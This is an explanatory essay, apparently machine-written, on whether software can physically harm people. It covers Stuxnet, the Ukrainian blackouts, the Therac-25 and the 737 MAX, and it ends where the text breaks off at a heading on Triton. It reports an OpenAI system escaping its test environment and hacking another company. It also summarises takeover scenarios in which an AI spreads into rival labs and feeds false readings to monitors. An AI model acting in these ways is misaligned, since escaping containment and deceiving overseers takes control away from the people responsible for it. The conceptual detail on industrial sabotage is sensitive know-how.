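# The objection that software cannot hurt anyone physically, and the Stuxnet rebuttal

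## The claim that code has no physical reach, and the usual reply

The physical-reach objection is the argument that AI is harmless because software cannot act on the physical world. People who make it point out that an AI is a program running in a data centre, with no body. The usual answer is the Stuxnet reply, named after malware (malicious software) that sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran and that security researchers uncovered in 2010. People who give this reply often also mention the blackouts that hackers caused in Ukraine. They argue that software has already broken machines, so an AI's lack of a body does not protect people from it.

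The exchange returned to the press in 2026. In July an OpenAI system broke out of its test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, on its own. Fortune (2026) reported "Skynet Day" as the new shorthand for 22 July, after the AI that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) traces much of that month's alarm to the resignation. It also cites a poll in which 64% of roughly 2,300 people thought it at least somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival, though critics have accused the pollster of asking leading questions.

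People, usually sensible ones, repeatedly asked the novelist Alan Safahi how an AI could physically hurt anyone. *Please Don't Let the AI Read This* (Safahi, 2026) reports their objection: "It has no hands. It lives in a data center." Safahi had already needed an answer for a novel in which an AI runs the factories, power grids, water plants and hospitals. In the novel, the AI uses "hands we installed for it", which is close to a correct description of how computers affect the physical world.

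### How software moves matter

Engineers call equipment in which computers and physical processes work together "cyber-physical systems." Network World's *AI will likely shut down critical infrastructure on its own* (2026) quotes the research firm Gartner, which defines them as engineered systems that combine sensing, computation, control, networking and analytics to interact with the physical world. Power stations, waterworks and modern cars all fit the definition.

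A water tank illustrates the mechanism. A sensor in the tank turns the height of the water into an electrical signal. A programmable logic controller, which is a small industrial computer, reads the signal as a number, runs its program on that number and sets its outputs. It repeats this cycle, typically many times a second. If the program is written to run the pump whenever the level is below three metres, a reading of 2.9 makes the controller energise an output wire. That wire carries far too little power to lift water, but it closes a switch that connects the pump motor to the mains, and the tank fills. The motor is an actuator, a device that turns a signal into physical action. Valves and circuit breakers are actuators too. An industrial control system is the whole set of computers, sensors and devices that runs a plant, a grid or a waterworks in this way.

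The energy that does the damage is already in the plant, supplied by the grid, fuel, steam or gravity, and the software only controls when and where it flows. The amount of damage code can do therefore doesn't depend on its size or its lack of physical substance.

An attacker who wants the tank to overflow can rewrite the program, change the three-metre threshold to thirty, or leave the program alone and falsify the reading. A faulty sensor can also produce a false reading. The July 2025 blog post *Before You Build That AI Fallout Bunker…*, written to calm fears about AI, describes a family trip in a 1986 Cadillac whose throttle sensor had failed. While the engine idled normally, the sensor signalled to the car's computer that the engine was about to stall. The computer responded as its designers intended and sent more fuel to the engine, which revved.

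Hardware also limits the harm a program can do. A program can make actuators do only what they are physically capable of, and engineers usually add protection that software cannot override, such as a spring-loaded relief valve or a fuse. The potential harm therefore depends on which actuators the program can reach and what safeguards are in place.

Code can also cause physical effects through people. An operator in a control room watches a screen and rarely sees the tank itself. If the screen shows a normal level while the tank is overflowing, the operator leaves the pump alone. If it shows a false alarm, the operator may open a valve that should have stayed shut. Because this requires no connection between the software and the machine, it can happen even across an air gap, the absence of any network connection between a system and the internet. It is also the only way a chatbot that only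 produces text can have a physical effect, unless somebody connects that text to a tool that carries out commands.

### Three claims inside one objection

"Software cannot hurt anyone" can mean at least three things:

- no software can cause physical harm;
- an AI without a body cannot cause serious harm by itself;
- an AI without a body cannot cause human extinction.

The claims run from strongest to weakest. If no software could cause physical harm, then an AI could not cause serious physical harm, and an AI that could not do that could hardly wipe out humanity. The weaker claims do not imply the stronger ones. Someone can accept that malware breaks machines but doubt that an AI would manage it alone, or accept that an AI might black out a city but doubt that it could kill eight billion people.

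A single counterexample refutes the claim that no software can have physical effects. Stuxnet is one, and so is any fault in a computer that controls something heavy, hot or fast.

Stuxnet is much weaker evidence against the claim about what an AI can do by itself, because people chose the target, wrote the code and released it. The case shows that an attack doesn't need a body at the point of impact, but not whether software could do the planning that people did. Refuting this claim would require a case, or a convincing test, in which an AI system did that planning.

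The claim also depends on what "by itself" means. If it means "without any connection that people built", the claim is true but trivial, because no malware could work without such connections. If it means "without a person who intends the harm", an accident would refute it, and several people in the field consider an accident a real possibility. In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), General Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, said that a state that has broken into the systems behind another country's food or water could accidentally cause an outage if it lost control of an AI agent. Gartner's forecast doesn't involve an intruder. According to Network World, the firm expects AI problems to shut down critical infrastructure in a major country by 2028, as operators hand industrial controls over to autonomous agents. Neither the warning nor the forecast is evidence that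 such an accident has already happened.

Unlike the other claims, the extinction claim can't be tested by waiting for a counterexample. Evidence about it has to come from analyzing what extinction would require, and damage inside one Iranian plant is of very little help in that analysis.

### Who holds which version

Few named people defend the blanket claim. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of objections to AI risk, lists "AI doesn't have a Body and so can't Hurt Us" and calls it common, but names nobody who makes it. Yampolskiy answers, without mentioning Stuxnet, that anyone with internet access can affect the world through hired help, digital currencies, connected devices, infrastructure or DNA synthesis. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong, likewise attributes the thought that computers have no arms and legs to "people who first encounter this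 debate".

The Cadillac post accepts that software can physically hurt people and disputes only that it has a mind. It defines software as a series of instructions that a machine obeys, adds "That's it", and dismisses the idea that AI is becoming dangerous. Yet it attributes a factory robot's apparent attack on its handlers to a program that activated servos (small precise motors) when it should not have, and concludes that poor programming is "extremely dangerous".

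*Stuxnet, not Skynet* opens with three better-known sceptics, and none of them holds the blanket claim either. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that the causal story from training GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 to the death of all carbon-based life had "a few too many gaps". Aaronson was doubting that particular models would cause extinction, as a commenter under the essay pointed out in his defence. Michael Shermer, who founded the Skeptics Society, saw no pathway from AI to extinction or the end of civilisation. Shermer's reason, in a remark that Yampolskiy quotes, was that doomsday scenarios involve "a long sequence of if-then contingencies", any of which might fail. This argument from probability would apply equally to an AI with a body.

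The third sceptic, the economics blogger Noah Smith, comes closest to the physical-reach objection. In *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (Noahpinion, 2023), he considers ways humanity might die, including nuclear war, engineered diseases and killer robots. He finds "no plausible mechanism" by which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, could bring any of them about. Smith argues that an LLM only talks: it can tell a human to do things, but "there's really no way it can 'tell' a robot to do things", and it cannot get into a banking system unless engineers build and train it for that. He therefore held two of the three claims, that a language model could not do serious harm by itself and that it could not cause extinction, but only for the models of early 2023. He grants that a future artificial general intelligence "might indeed kill us all".

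Readers quickly attacked the robot argument in the comments at Noahpinion (2023). One pointed to a descendant of a language model that could already operate a robot. Another cited research on models that call external tools and asked what would happen if some of those tools could run code. Others complained that Smith was rebutting a view almost nobody held, since the worry had always been about later systems.

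About three years later, in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, Smith conceded the main point. He admits he had treated a language model as something that talks to people, when code is also a language and a model can learn to write it and carry out whole programming jobs. Smith observes that more or less every tractor, harvester and food-processing machine in the developed world now runs on software, so an AI that writes or corrupts that software could in principle stop the food supply. He still thinks AI will need humans to do its physical work for years, and he ranks a robot army low among his worries. His case shows how the objection can fail when its premise goes out of date. The premise about talking machines was roughly right when he wrote it, but it stopped being right once engineers built the connection his argument had identified as missing.

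The clearest recent statement of the objection is Rob Archer's column *So AI Is Going to Kill Us All. How, Exactly?* (2026). Archer grants that AI can reach the physical world through drones, industrial robots and self-driving vehicles, but insists that "there still has to be a bridge between software and the physical world". He argues that robots require mines, refineries and chip factories, and that people can cut the power or bulldoze the machinery. He also distinguishes between killing huge numbers of people, ending modern civilisation and making the species extinct, which he thinks other writers conflate. He finds it "much easier to imagine" AI helping to bring down civilisation than causing extinction. His objection is therefore only to the extinction claim, and citing Stuxnet in reply would repeat a point he has already conceded.

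Some sceptics are easily mistaken for supporters of this objection, but their doubts do not depend on whether software has physical reach. Franzen doubts that AI will exterminate humanity because he believes an AI powerful enough to do so would be intelligent enough to value human existence, and because people would have other powerful AIs to fight back with. Nigel Shadbolt, a professor of artificial intelligence quoted in Kelly's *Will the Machines Ever Rise Up?*, says that "of course" people can build systems that are an existential threat, by inadvertently giving them control over parts of our lives, but he denies that the systems would act "on their own volition".

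A US congressman raised a cruder, related objection while arguing for light regulation. He allowed that AI might do considerable damage but ruled out "an army of evil robots" bent on conquest. Butterick, in *Domination*, calls this the Skynet fallacy. An autonomous AI would have no economic reason to build humanoid soldiers when simpler and cheaper methods exist, so the absurdity of robot soldiers is no reason to dismiss those methods.

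### What people take Stuxnet to show

80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice on global problems, cites Stuxnet as evidence that an AI could gain power by hacking. Its *What could an AI-caused existential catastrophe actually look like?* lists seven techniques by which an AI might take power from humans, and includes Stuxnet and a 2016 blackout in Ukraine under hacking. It argues that software is full of vulnerabilities, and that professional testers often get into banks and national grids. Human hackers have already destroyed centrifuges that had no internet connection, and have cut off electricity. It concludes that a much more capable AI could probably hack almost any system, and that control of a crucial system would be "a form of real-world power over humans". The historical cases support the claims about human hackers, but the claim that an AI could break into nearly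 anything is an extrapolation that needs separate evidence about what AI systems can do.

The futurist David Wood uses Stuxnet to answer a whole class of objections in advance. *What are the minimum conditions for software global catastrophe?* (Wood, 2023) refers to "software" where others write "AI", because "not even the smuggest of dismissers" denies that software exists and can cause harm. Wood's examples are Stuxnet and the 2017 malware WannaCry, which disabled hospital equipment. Wood then lists five conditions for a catastrophe: the software can influence events in the real world, directly or through people; it has access to physical mechanisms that can seriously harm humans; it operates in ways people might fail to understand; it can anticipate and counter what people do; and it acts fast or stealthily enough that nobody switches it off in time.

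Stuxnet is good evidence that software can meet the list's conditions of influence and access, and some evidence that it can meet the condition of stealth. It is no evidence that software can anticipate countermeasures, because the people who wrote it did that. (A reader of Wood's post suggested that this condition may be unnecessary, since an AI could launch fifty plans at once and need only one or two to succeed.) Replacing "AI" with "software" quickly refutes the blanket claim that code cannot cause physical harm, but it also sets aside whatever distinguishes AI from other software, which is what the remaining dispute is about.

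*Stuxnet, not Skynet* uses Stuxnet as an example of deceiving people more than of breaking machinery. The essay describes a superhuman AI that takes over the company hosting it, spreads into rival laboratories, persuades people to automate their economies and armies, and only then kills them with drones, robots or a virus. It argues that Stuxnet's secret damage makes it plausible that an AI could tamper with competitors' systems unnoticed. It also uses the false information Stuxnet gave to Iranian technicians as the model for a world in which monitoring screens no longer show what is happening.

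One commenter on *Stuxnet, not Skynet* replied that the story "concedes the entire argument". If the AI needs robot factories, killer drones and virus laboratories, the commenter argued, then societies should control those "end-effectors" and leave intelligence alone. This policy is the most useful form of the physical-reach objection. The account of sensors and actuators above partly supports it, because software can do nothing without access to an actuator or a person. The commenter acknowledged that the policy might fail if an AI were persuasive enough to get past human control, or if nobody could identify the dangerous equipment in advance. Stuxnet is a reason not to be complacent about such controls, because it reached sensitive centrifuges that their owners had kept off the internet.

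The contrast between Stuxnet and Skynet reappeared on the news site Truthdig in September 2026, this time in reply to a different objection. *Stuxnet Versus Skynet* (Flatley, 2026) proposes that an AI apocalypse may require no conscious machines, only far more powerful attack worms of the kind released against Iran. This answers people who think a machine must be conscious to be dangerous, an objection that Yampolskiy's survey lists separately from the one about bodies. Later that month, *The Nation* published *How AI Could Kill Us All* (Klare, 2026), which maps pathways to extinction.

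Dubber and Lazar try to supply what Stuxnet lacks in a related academic argument. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, they argue that autonomous AI cyber-weapons are a credible pathway to catastrophe. Such weapons could replicate, spread and embed themselves in many places at once, which would make them harder to contain than any physical weapon. On this argument, lacking a body is an advantage, because a robot is in one place and somebody can destroy it there.

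### Critics who reject extinction talk and still see danger to life

Someone can reject the extinction claim and still think software is dangerous. Joy Buolamwini (2023), known for research on bias in facial analysis, takes this position in *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, an excerpt from the book *Unmasking AI* that *MIT Technology Review* ran in October. Buolamwini does not believe that AI systems by themselves pose an existential risk as superintelligent agents, but opposes building AI into weapons because of the lethal dangers. The excerpt also argues that self-driving cars that fail to track pedestrians, police robots, and false identification of criminal suspects can already put lives at risk.

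These examples cover both routes from code to physical effect. The car has its own actuators, but the false identification has no physical effect until a police officer acts on it. Hospital staff play the same role in a later case from the excerpt, which AIPressRoom reposted, where a hospital uses AI to decide who gets treated first and a patient goes without care. Buolamwini writes there that AI systems "can kill us slowly" by denying people health care, housing and work. This harm involves no malware, and nobody intends it.

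Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* makes a similar argument, though of the harms it lists, which include defamation, surveillance and housing discrimination, only wrongful arrest is physical. Stuxnet does not answer these critics, because they already accept that software hurts people. They object that talk of extinction draws attention away from the victims.

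## What the Stuxnet code did at Natanz, and how well the damage is established

Iran enriched uranium at Natanz in gas centrifuges. Each centrifuge contains a rotor, a tall metal tube that spins about a thousand times a second and partly separates the lighter uranium that reactors and bombs need from the heavier kind. One centrifuge separates very little, so Iran linked them in cascades. At the time, each cascade held 164 centrifuges in 15 stages.

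The IR-1 centrifuges at Natanz broke often. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) traces the model to a European design of around 1970 that the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan stole. Iran never got it to run reliably but could build centrifuges faster than they crashed, so it added a protection system that kept each cascade running when centrifuges failed. Valves cut off any centrifuge that started to vibrate, and other valves released gas when the pressure in a stage rose too high.

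### From office computers to rotors

Langner, a control-system security specialist who helped decode Stuxnet in 2010, distinguishes three layers in such an attack. Malware spreads through the IT layer, made up of ordinary computers and networks, and then manipulates the second layer, the industrial control system. The damage occurs in the physical layer, which at Natanz meant the rotors. They could break if the gas pressure or the speed rose too far. An attacker has to plan backward from what would break the machine to the signals that would cause it. Langner found that the attackers exploited no programming errors on the controllers and instead used functions that the equipment offers by design.

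People had to carry the code across the plant's air gap. Somebody had to install the earliest version directly on an engineer's computer or pass it on in an infected file on a USB stick. The later version copied itself, but only between computers on the same trusted network or through USB sticks. Langner argues that the attackers infected contractors, whose security was weaker than the plant's, and that the contractors then connected their own laptops and USB sticks to its most critical systems. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, suggest that Natanz employees may have brought the code in after using infected personal computers. Both accounts assume that these people carried it unknowingly.

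### The gas-pressure routine

Stuxnet contained two attack routines, and most popular accounts describe only the later one. The earlier routine attacked the protection system. In 2007, an unidentified person submitted a sample of it to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, but no one recognized it as malware for six years.

When conditions in the plant matched its trigger, the code recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop to the operators' screens and the automatic alarms. Meanwhile, it closed valves so that gas kept entering the centrifuges but could not leave, and the pressure rose.

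If the attackers had let this continue, the gas could have turned solid and wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once. Langner infers that they wanted to avoid this, because the code monitored the machines closely and could stop early. Sudden mass destruction would have led Iranian engineers to the cause, whereas rotors that wore out early would have looked like more of the usual trouble. He does not know whether the routine worked, and it may have had no effect.

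### The rotor-speed routine

In 2009 the attackers switched to a simpler routine aimed at the motors. A Belarusian antivirus company found this version in 2010. The code first raised the centrifuges' target speed to 1,410 hertz (revolutions per second) in a 15-minute attack, then restored normal operation. About 27 days later it lowered the target speed to 2 hertz and raised it again, which took 50 minutes. After another 27 days the cycle restarted. On this schedule the code interfered with the rotors for only about seven hours a year.

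Speed is dangerous because the rotor's wall has to hold itself together as it turns. The wall moves at v = πdf, where d is the rotor's diameter and f the number of revolutions per second. Albright and colleagues' figures imply a diameter of about 10 centimetres:

- at the normal 1,064 hertz, v = π × 0.1 × 1,064 ≈ 334 metres per second;
- at the commanded 1,410 hertz, v = π × 0.1 × 1,410 ≈ 443 metres per second.

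Albright and colleagues put the limit for the aluminium rotor's wall speed at about 440 to 450 metres per second, roughly the speed that the commanded 1,410 hertz would produce. The stress in a thin spinning tube is its density times the square of its wall speed, so raising the speed by 33%, from 1,064 to 1,410 hertz, raises the stress by about 76%. An official close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visited the plant, told Albright's team that Iran often ran its centrifuges at only 1,007 hertz. From that speed, the stress would almost double.

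Albright and colleagues think the 15 minutes probably ran out before the rotors reached the commanded speed, although the rotors may have spun fast enough to be destroyed anyway. Langner doubts that the first run broke many rotors, since the code used a different tactic a month later.

The slowdown exploited another weakness. The IR-1 runs above its critical speeds, at which the rotor resonates and shakes, so slowing and restarting it can take the rotor through them again. How far it slowed is uncertain. Langner describes a near standstill, while Albright and colleagues calculate that the frequency may have fallen by less than 200 hertz in the time available. A drop that small would have taken the rotor through fewer critical speeds, if any.

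This routine suspended the plant's own control program instead of replaying recorded readings. The last normal speed stayed in the controller's memory, so any screen that displayed that value would have shown the usual constant number. The routine also switched off warnings in the devices that powered the motors. Even so, it hid the attack less well than the earlier routine had. Langner points out that staff in the hall could have heard 164 centrifuges winding down if they had taken off their ear protection.

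### Inferring the damage from inspectors' counts

There is no public record of how many controllers Stuxnet infected. The estimate of about 1,000 broken centrifuges comes from the IAEA's quarterly reports, which counted the cascades that were installed and running. Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, compared those counts with what analysts had found in the code.

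The trouble was concentrated in one section of the plant, which held 18 cascades. Twelve of them were enriching uranium in June 2009, ten in August and six in November. The IAEA's February 2010 report showed 11 cascades disconnected. These held 1,804 centrifuges, not all of which were necessarily broken. Albright and colleagues estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010.

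The plant had 8,692 centrifuges installed at its peak in November 2009, and officials close to the IAEA said that 10% could fail each year in normal operation. If that rate applied to every installed machine, about 870 would fail in a year, or 220 in three months. Losing 1,000 over a relatively short period is well above that, but some of the 1,000 would probably have failed without sabotage.

The evidence that Stuxnet caused the damage is the timing and the match between the code and the machines. The code contained the IR-1 centrifuge's normal frequency, 1,064 hertz, and set a maximum frequency close to the speed at which the rotor would fly apart. The main rival explanation is a batch of badly made centrifuges. Albright and colleagues consider this possible, but it does not explain why the machines took so long to fail.

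The evidence that Stuxnet caused the damage also has gaps. The code attacked only if it found enough motor-control devices from two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian, and Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used either. They also could not tell whether independent safety systems had saved some of the centrifuges. They call Stuxnet a "reasonable explanation" for the apparent damage and list the questions that remain. Langner, writing three years later with a much fuller understanding of the code, still calls the outcome unclear and says the problems inspectors recorded in 2009 could in theory have had another cause.

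Iranian officials supplied the most direct evidence. In November 2010 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said that the country's enemies had succeeded in "creating problems for a limited number of our centrifuges" with software installed in electronic parts. Iran had good reason to play down its losses, so the admission is credible. But he did not name Stuxnet or give a number, and six days earlier the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation had said that vigilance had prevented any harm. The admission strongly supports the claim that software damaged Iranian centrifuges. The figure of 1,000 and its attribution to Stuxnet are still inferences, though good ones.

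### Whether it set Iran back

Iran's output of enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, the same months in which the centrifuges disappeared from the counts, and it stayed at the higher level. Albright and colleagues suggest that operators may have quickly replaced broken machines in the cascades that were still enriching. They also note that the plant later used more gas for each unit of product, a sign of inefficiency that Stuxnet may or may not have caused.

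Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, takes the most sceptical view. She calls the evidence of Stuxnet's impact circumstantial and inconclusive, and argues that the attack may even have benefited Tehran overall. In passages quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*, she relies on IAEA inventory data, which show the plant's performance increasing year on year. She allows that it might have increased faster without the attack, but insists that "there was no setback during that period".

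The Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, reports that initial assessments put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at three to five years, and that later ones reduced this to months, with about 980 centrifuges damaged. Langner estimates two years. He thinks Stuxnet was meant to shorten the centrifuges' lives and make Iran's engineers doubt their own competence, so critics who fault it for destroying too little have misread its purpose. Iran had about 5,000 spare centrifuges in the summer of 2010, more than it was operating, so he thinks even losing every running machine would not have delayed it by more than two years.

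Those spares also explain how Stuxnet could have broken many centrifuges without reducing output. Barzashka's argument is strong evidence against calling Stuxnet a strategic success, but much weaker evidence that nothing broke. The physical-reach objection depends only on whether something broke.

### Who built it, and what it took

Most public information about who made Stuxnet comes from journalists who interviewed American officials, above all David Sanger of *The New York Times* in 2012. Aanonsen (2025) compiles these accounts in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Amsterdam. According to them, the United States and Israel developed Stuxnet in an operation called Olympic Games, which involved the US National Security Agency and Israel's Unit 8200, with the CIA in overall charge. President George W. Bush reportedly wanted an alternative to supporting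 an Israeli air strike or relying on diplomacy. Aanonsen warns that the operation is still classified and that the sources are opaque and selective.

Building Stuxnet required far more than programming. Langner concludes that the attackers must have tested the code on a working cascade filled with real uranium gas, because both routines affect empty centrifuges quite differently. They also needed detailed knowledge of the plant's layout and operation, which they could not have learned from network data alone. He estimates that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack.

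Despite this, Langner denies that a comparable attack on Western infrastructure would require a state. An attacker who did not care about secrecy could skip most of that effort. Unlike a secret enrichment site, power stations and chemical plants use standard equipment from a few suppliers, so knowledge gained at one plant applies to others. He admits that he cannot explain why nobody had yet tried.

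Slayton reached the opposite conclusion in an analysis for the Belfer Center at Harvard. Running an industrial plant takes a lot of tacit knowledge, which engineers pass on to one another without writing it down, so hackers cannot steal it from a computer. Obtaining it requires spies on the ground, which is expensive and risky. The political scientist Jon Lindsay likewise argued in 2013 that Stuxnet contradicts the popular idea that cyber-weapons favour the weak. He thought such weapons slightly strengthen states that are already powerful, because they are difficult to build.

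The two sides partly have different attacks in mind. Slayton's example is covert sabotage with a precise physical effect, and Langner agrees that Stuxnet needed a state behind it. The copycat attacks he describes would be cruder and would hit many similar targets openly. The two still disagree about how much plant knowledge even a crude attack needs, and Stuxnet is not evidence either way because it was not a crude attack.

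After Iran blocked Stuxnet's connection to the attackers' servers in August 2010, the code ran without supervision, as its makers had intended. They had never had a technical means of stopping it. But it could only carry out a plan that people had fixed in advance. According to Langner, changes that Iran later made to its cascades, such as the number of centrifuges in each, would have made the pressure routine useless.

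### Was it the first?

*The Story of the Secret Cyber Attack on Iran's Nuclear Sites* (2025) repeats the usual description of Stuxnet as the first known malware to cause physical destruction. Segal, in *Cyber Conflict After Stuxnet*, is more careful, noting that code had already produced physical effects under controlled conditions and that Stuxnet did so "in the wild". Lindsay, more narrowly still, calls it the first computer network attack known to cause physical damage across international boundaries.

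Lindsay qualifies his claim because of two earlier cases. A former US official wrote that the CIA tampered with software that the Soviet Union stole, and that the software blew up a Siberian pipeline in 1982. Lindsay notes that another scholar found little to corroborate the story, although such an explosion should have had plenty of witnesses. He also mentions a 1999 virus that could overwrite a computer's basic start-up software and leave the machine useless, which is physical damage only in a loose sense.

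The history became more complicated in April 2026, when SentinelOne's *fast16* described sabotage malware whose core components date from 2005. The malware altered the results of high-precision engineering software while the programs ran. It also spread to other computers in the same facility, so repeating a calculation on a second machine would give the same wrong answer. Symantec's *Fast16* then identified two of the targeted programs, both of which can simulate explosions. The malware interfered only when the simulated material passed a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre, which uranium reaches only under the shock of an implosion bomb. Symantec concludes that the attackers were tampering with simulations of nuclear detonations.

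Schneier (2026) writes in *Fast16 Malware* that fast16 is almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States, and that it was deployed against Iran. The evidence for this is suggestive. The name "fast16" appears in a leaked list of other hacking tools that US National Security Agency operators were told to leave alone, and public reports had linked one of the two programs to Iranian weapons research.

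Fast16 has replaced Stuxnet as the earliest known sabotage malware of this sophistication, but not as the first to break machinery. It changed numbers in a simulation, so it could have had a physical effect only through the people who trusted those numbers. SentinelOne mentions catastrophic damage to equipment only as a possibility, and Symantec says it remains unclear how the users reacted. Stuxnet is still the first malware known to have destroyed industrial equipment outside a test, if one accepts the inference from the inspectors' counts.

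### What the popular version gets wrong

Most accounts attribute Stuxnet's best-known feature, its false readings, to the wrong routine. In 2025, for example, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ described code that altered the centrifuges' speed while feeding false data to the monitoring systems. Langner calls this the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet, since only the pressure routine replayed false readings. Stuxnet still shows that software can deceive operators, but the routine that did so is the one whose effect is least known.

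Langner thinks that contractors carried Stuxnet to their other clients and that it then spread abroad through those clients' remote connections. In another account, a programming error let it escape from Natanz onto the internet. Langner considers this impossible as told, because an infected controller held none of the code that Stuxnet used to spread and so could not infect an engineer's laptop. Stuxnet eventually reached roughly 100,000 computers. Nearly all of them suffered no physical harm, because the attack routines ran only where they found equipment arranged like that at Natanz.

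Popular accounts also state as fact that Stuxnet destroyed 1,000 centrifuges, although this is a well-supported estimate. Some add that the destruction crippled Iran's nuclear programme, a claim that conflicts with the production figures.

Nobody is known to have been injured by Stuxnet. Russia warned in January 2011 that it could have caused a new Chernobyl, according to a Reuters report that Lindsay cites, but the investigations of Natanz describe broken centrifuges and frustrated engineers, with no casualties. Rebutting the literal claim that software cannot hurt people therefore requires a different case with victims.

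## Attacks on power grids and plants, and software faults that killed people

The clearest cases of software killing people are accidents. Investigators have documented two in great detail: the overdoses from the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, and the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX.

### A radiation machine and an airliner

The Therac-25, a machine that treated patients with either electrons or X-rays, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and at least three of them died as a result. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed what happened in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). To make X-rays, the machine fired an electron beam of roughly a hundred times the usual current at a metal target. If that beam fired while the target was out of the way, it hit the patient at full strength.

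In Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, the operator of a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine typed the code for X-rays by mistake and changed it to electrons within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. One part of the program missed the correction, so the machine moved the X-ray target away but kept the beam at X-ray strength. After the first overdose, the screen showed only "Malfunction 54". The operator, who was used to harmless error messages, pressed the key to continue, and the beam hit the patient again. The doctor had prescribed 180 rads, but later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads on about a square centimetre of the patient's back. The patient died five months later. The same error killed another patient at the clinic that spring.

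A different error caused a fatal overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. During set-up, the program repeatedly added 1 to a variable and checked the position of the machine's turntable only when that variable was not zero. The variable occupied one byte, which can hold only the numbers 0 to 255, so adding 1 to 255 gave 0. The program therefore skipped the check on every 256th pass, and the operator happened to start the treatment on one of those.

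The manufacturer's previous model, the Therac-20, had a similar programming error, but it only blew fuses, because independent hardware blocked the beam. The manufacturer left that hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. In February 1987 regulators told hospitals to stop using the Therac-25 for routine treatments until the company had made changes, including a hardware safeguard.

The software on the 737 MAX did what its specification required. Boeing had fitted larger engines further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added MCAS, a program that tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, although the aircraft carried two.

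On Lion Air Flight 610, on 29 October 2018, that sensor was wrong by about 21 degrees. MCAS kept pushing the nose down, and the pilots countered it more than twenty times before they lost control. All 189 people on board died. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the reliance on one sensor, the omission of MCAS from the pilots' manuals, and a faulty repair of the sensor. The day before, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely after cutting power to the motor that moves the tail.

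Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 and killed 157 people, bringing the total from both crashes to 346. Its crew also cut the power to the tail's trim motor, but at high speed they could not adjust the tail by hand. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS. American investigators agreed that it played a part but thought the report covered the crew's actions too briefly. Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide, and the United States let it fly again 20 months later, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare readings from both sensors.

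These deaths refute the literal claim that software cannot hurt anyone more directly than Stuxnet does. They are consistent with the view of sceptics such as the columnist Rob Archer, who says that software needs a bridge to the physical world. Engineers built that bridge deliberately when they put software in control of a particle beam and an airliner's tail. In both machines, they also left out an independent check that could have caught the error.

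### The Ukrainian blackouts

On 23 December 2015, hackers switched off power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. The Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016) calls it the first publicly acknowledged power outage caused by a cyberattack. E-ISAC, a North American grid-security body, and SANS, a security training institute, compiled the main technical account, *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), from public information.

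The attackers got into the companies' office networks with infected email attachments, stole passwords and spent months learning how the control systems worked. On the day of the attack, they used the companies' own control software remotely to open circuit breakers manually, without malware designed for industrial equipment. Some operators watched the cursor move across the screen and could not regain control of it. Packt's *Analysis of a real-world cyber-physical attack* reports that at least 27 substations were taken offline.

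The attackers put much of their remaining effort into slowing the recovery. They corrupted the firmware (built-in software) of devices that carried commands to the substations, erased computers' hard drives and turned off the backup power for a server room and a telephone system. They also flooded a call centre with bogus calls. Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers manually, and all customers had power again within about six hours. Because the devices were ruined, the companies had to run parts of the network by hand for months.

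A year later, the attackers automated their attack. At 23:53 on 17 December 2016, a transmission substation near Kyiv lost power, and the city lost about 200 megawatts, around a fifth of its usual load at that hour. According to Slowik (2018), the utility switched to manual operation, began restoring power within 30 minutes, and finished in a little over an hour.

The malware, which researchers named Industroyer or CrashOverride, could send breaker commands in the standard languages that grid equipment uses. It also contained a tool for disabling protective relays, the devices that disconnect a line before a fault damages it. The tool failed because its programmers had written the relays' network addresses in the wrong order. The security firm Dragos argued in 2019 that the attack's real purpose was to disable the relays, so that staff rushing to reconnect the lines by hand would do so without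 protection and might wreck equipment. Dragos inferred this intent from the design of the code, and no such damage occurred.

There is strong evidence that Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, caused both blackouts. In 2020 US prosecutors charged six GRU officers over a series of attacks that included them, and security firms had already linked the attacks to the same group, known as Sandworm. No court has tried the officers. No deaths have been recorded from either blackout.

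Heating is a more dangerous target in winter. Dragos reported that in January 2024, malware sent false commands to heating controllers in Lviv and left more than 600 apartment buildings without heat for almost two days in freezing weather.

### Triton and the equipment that prevents explosions

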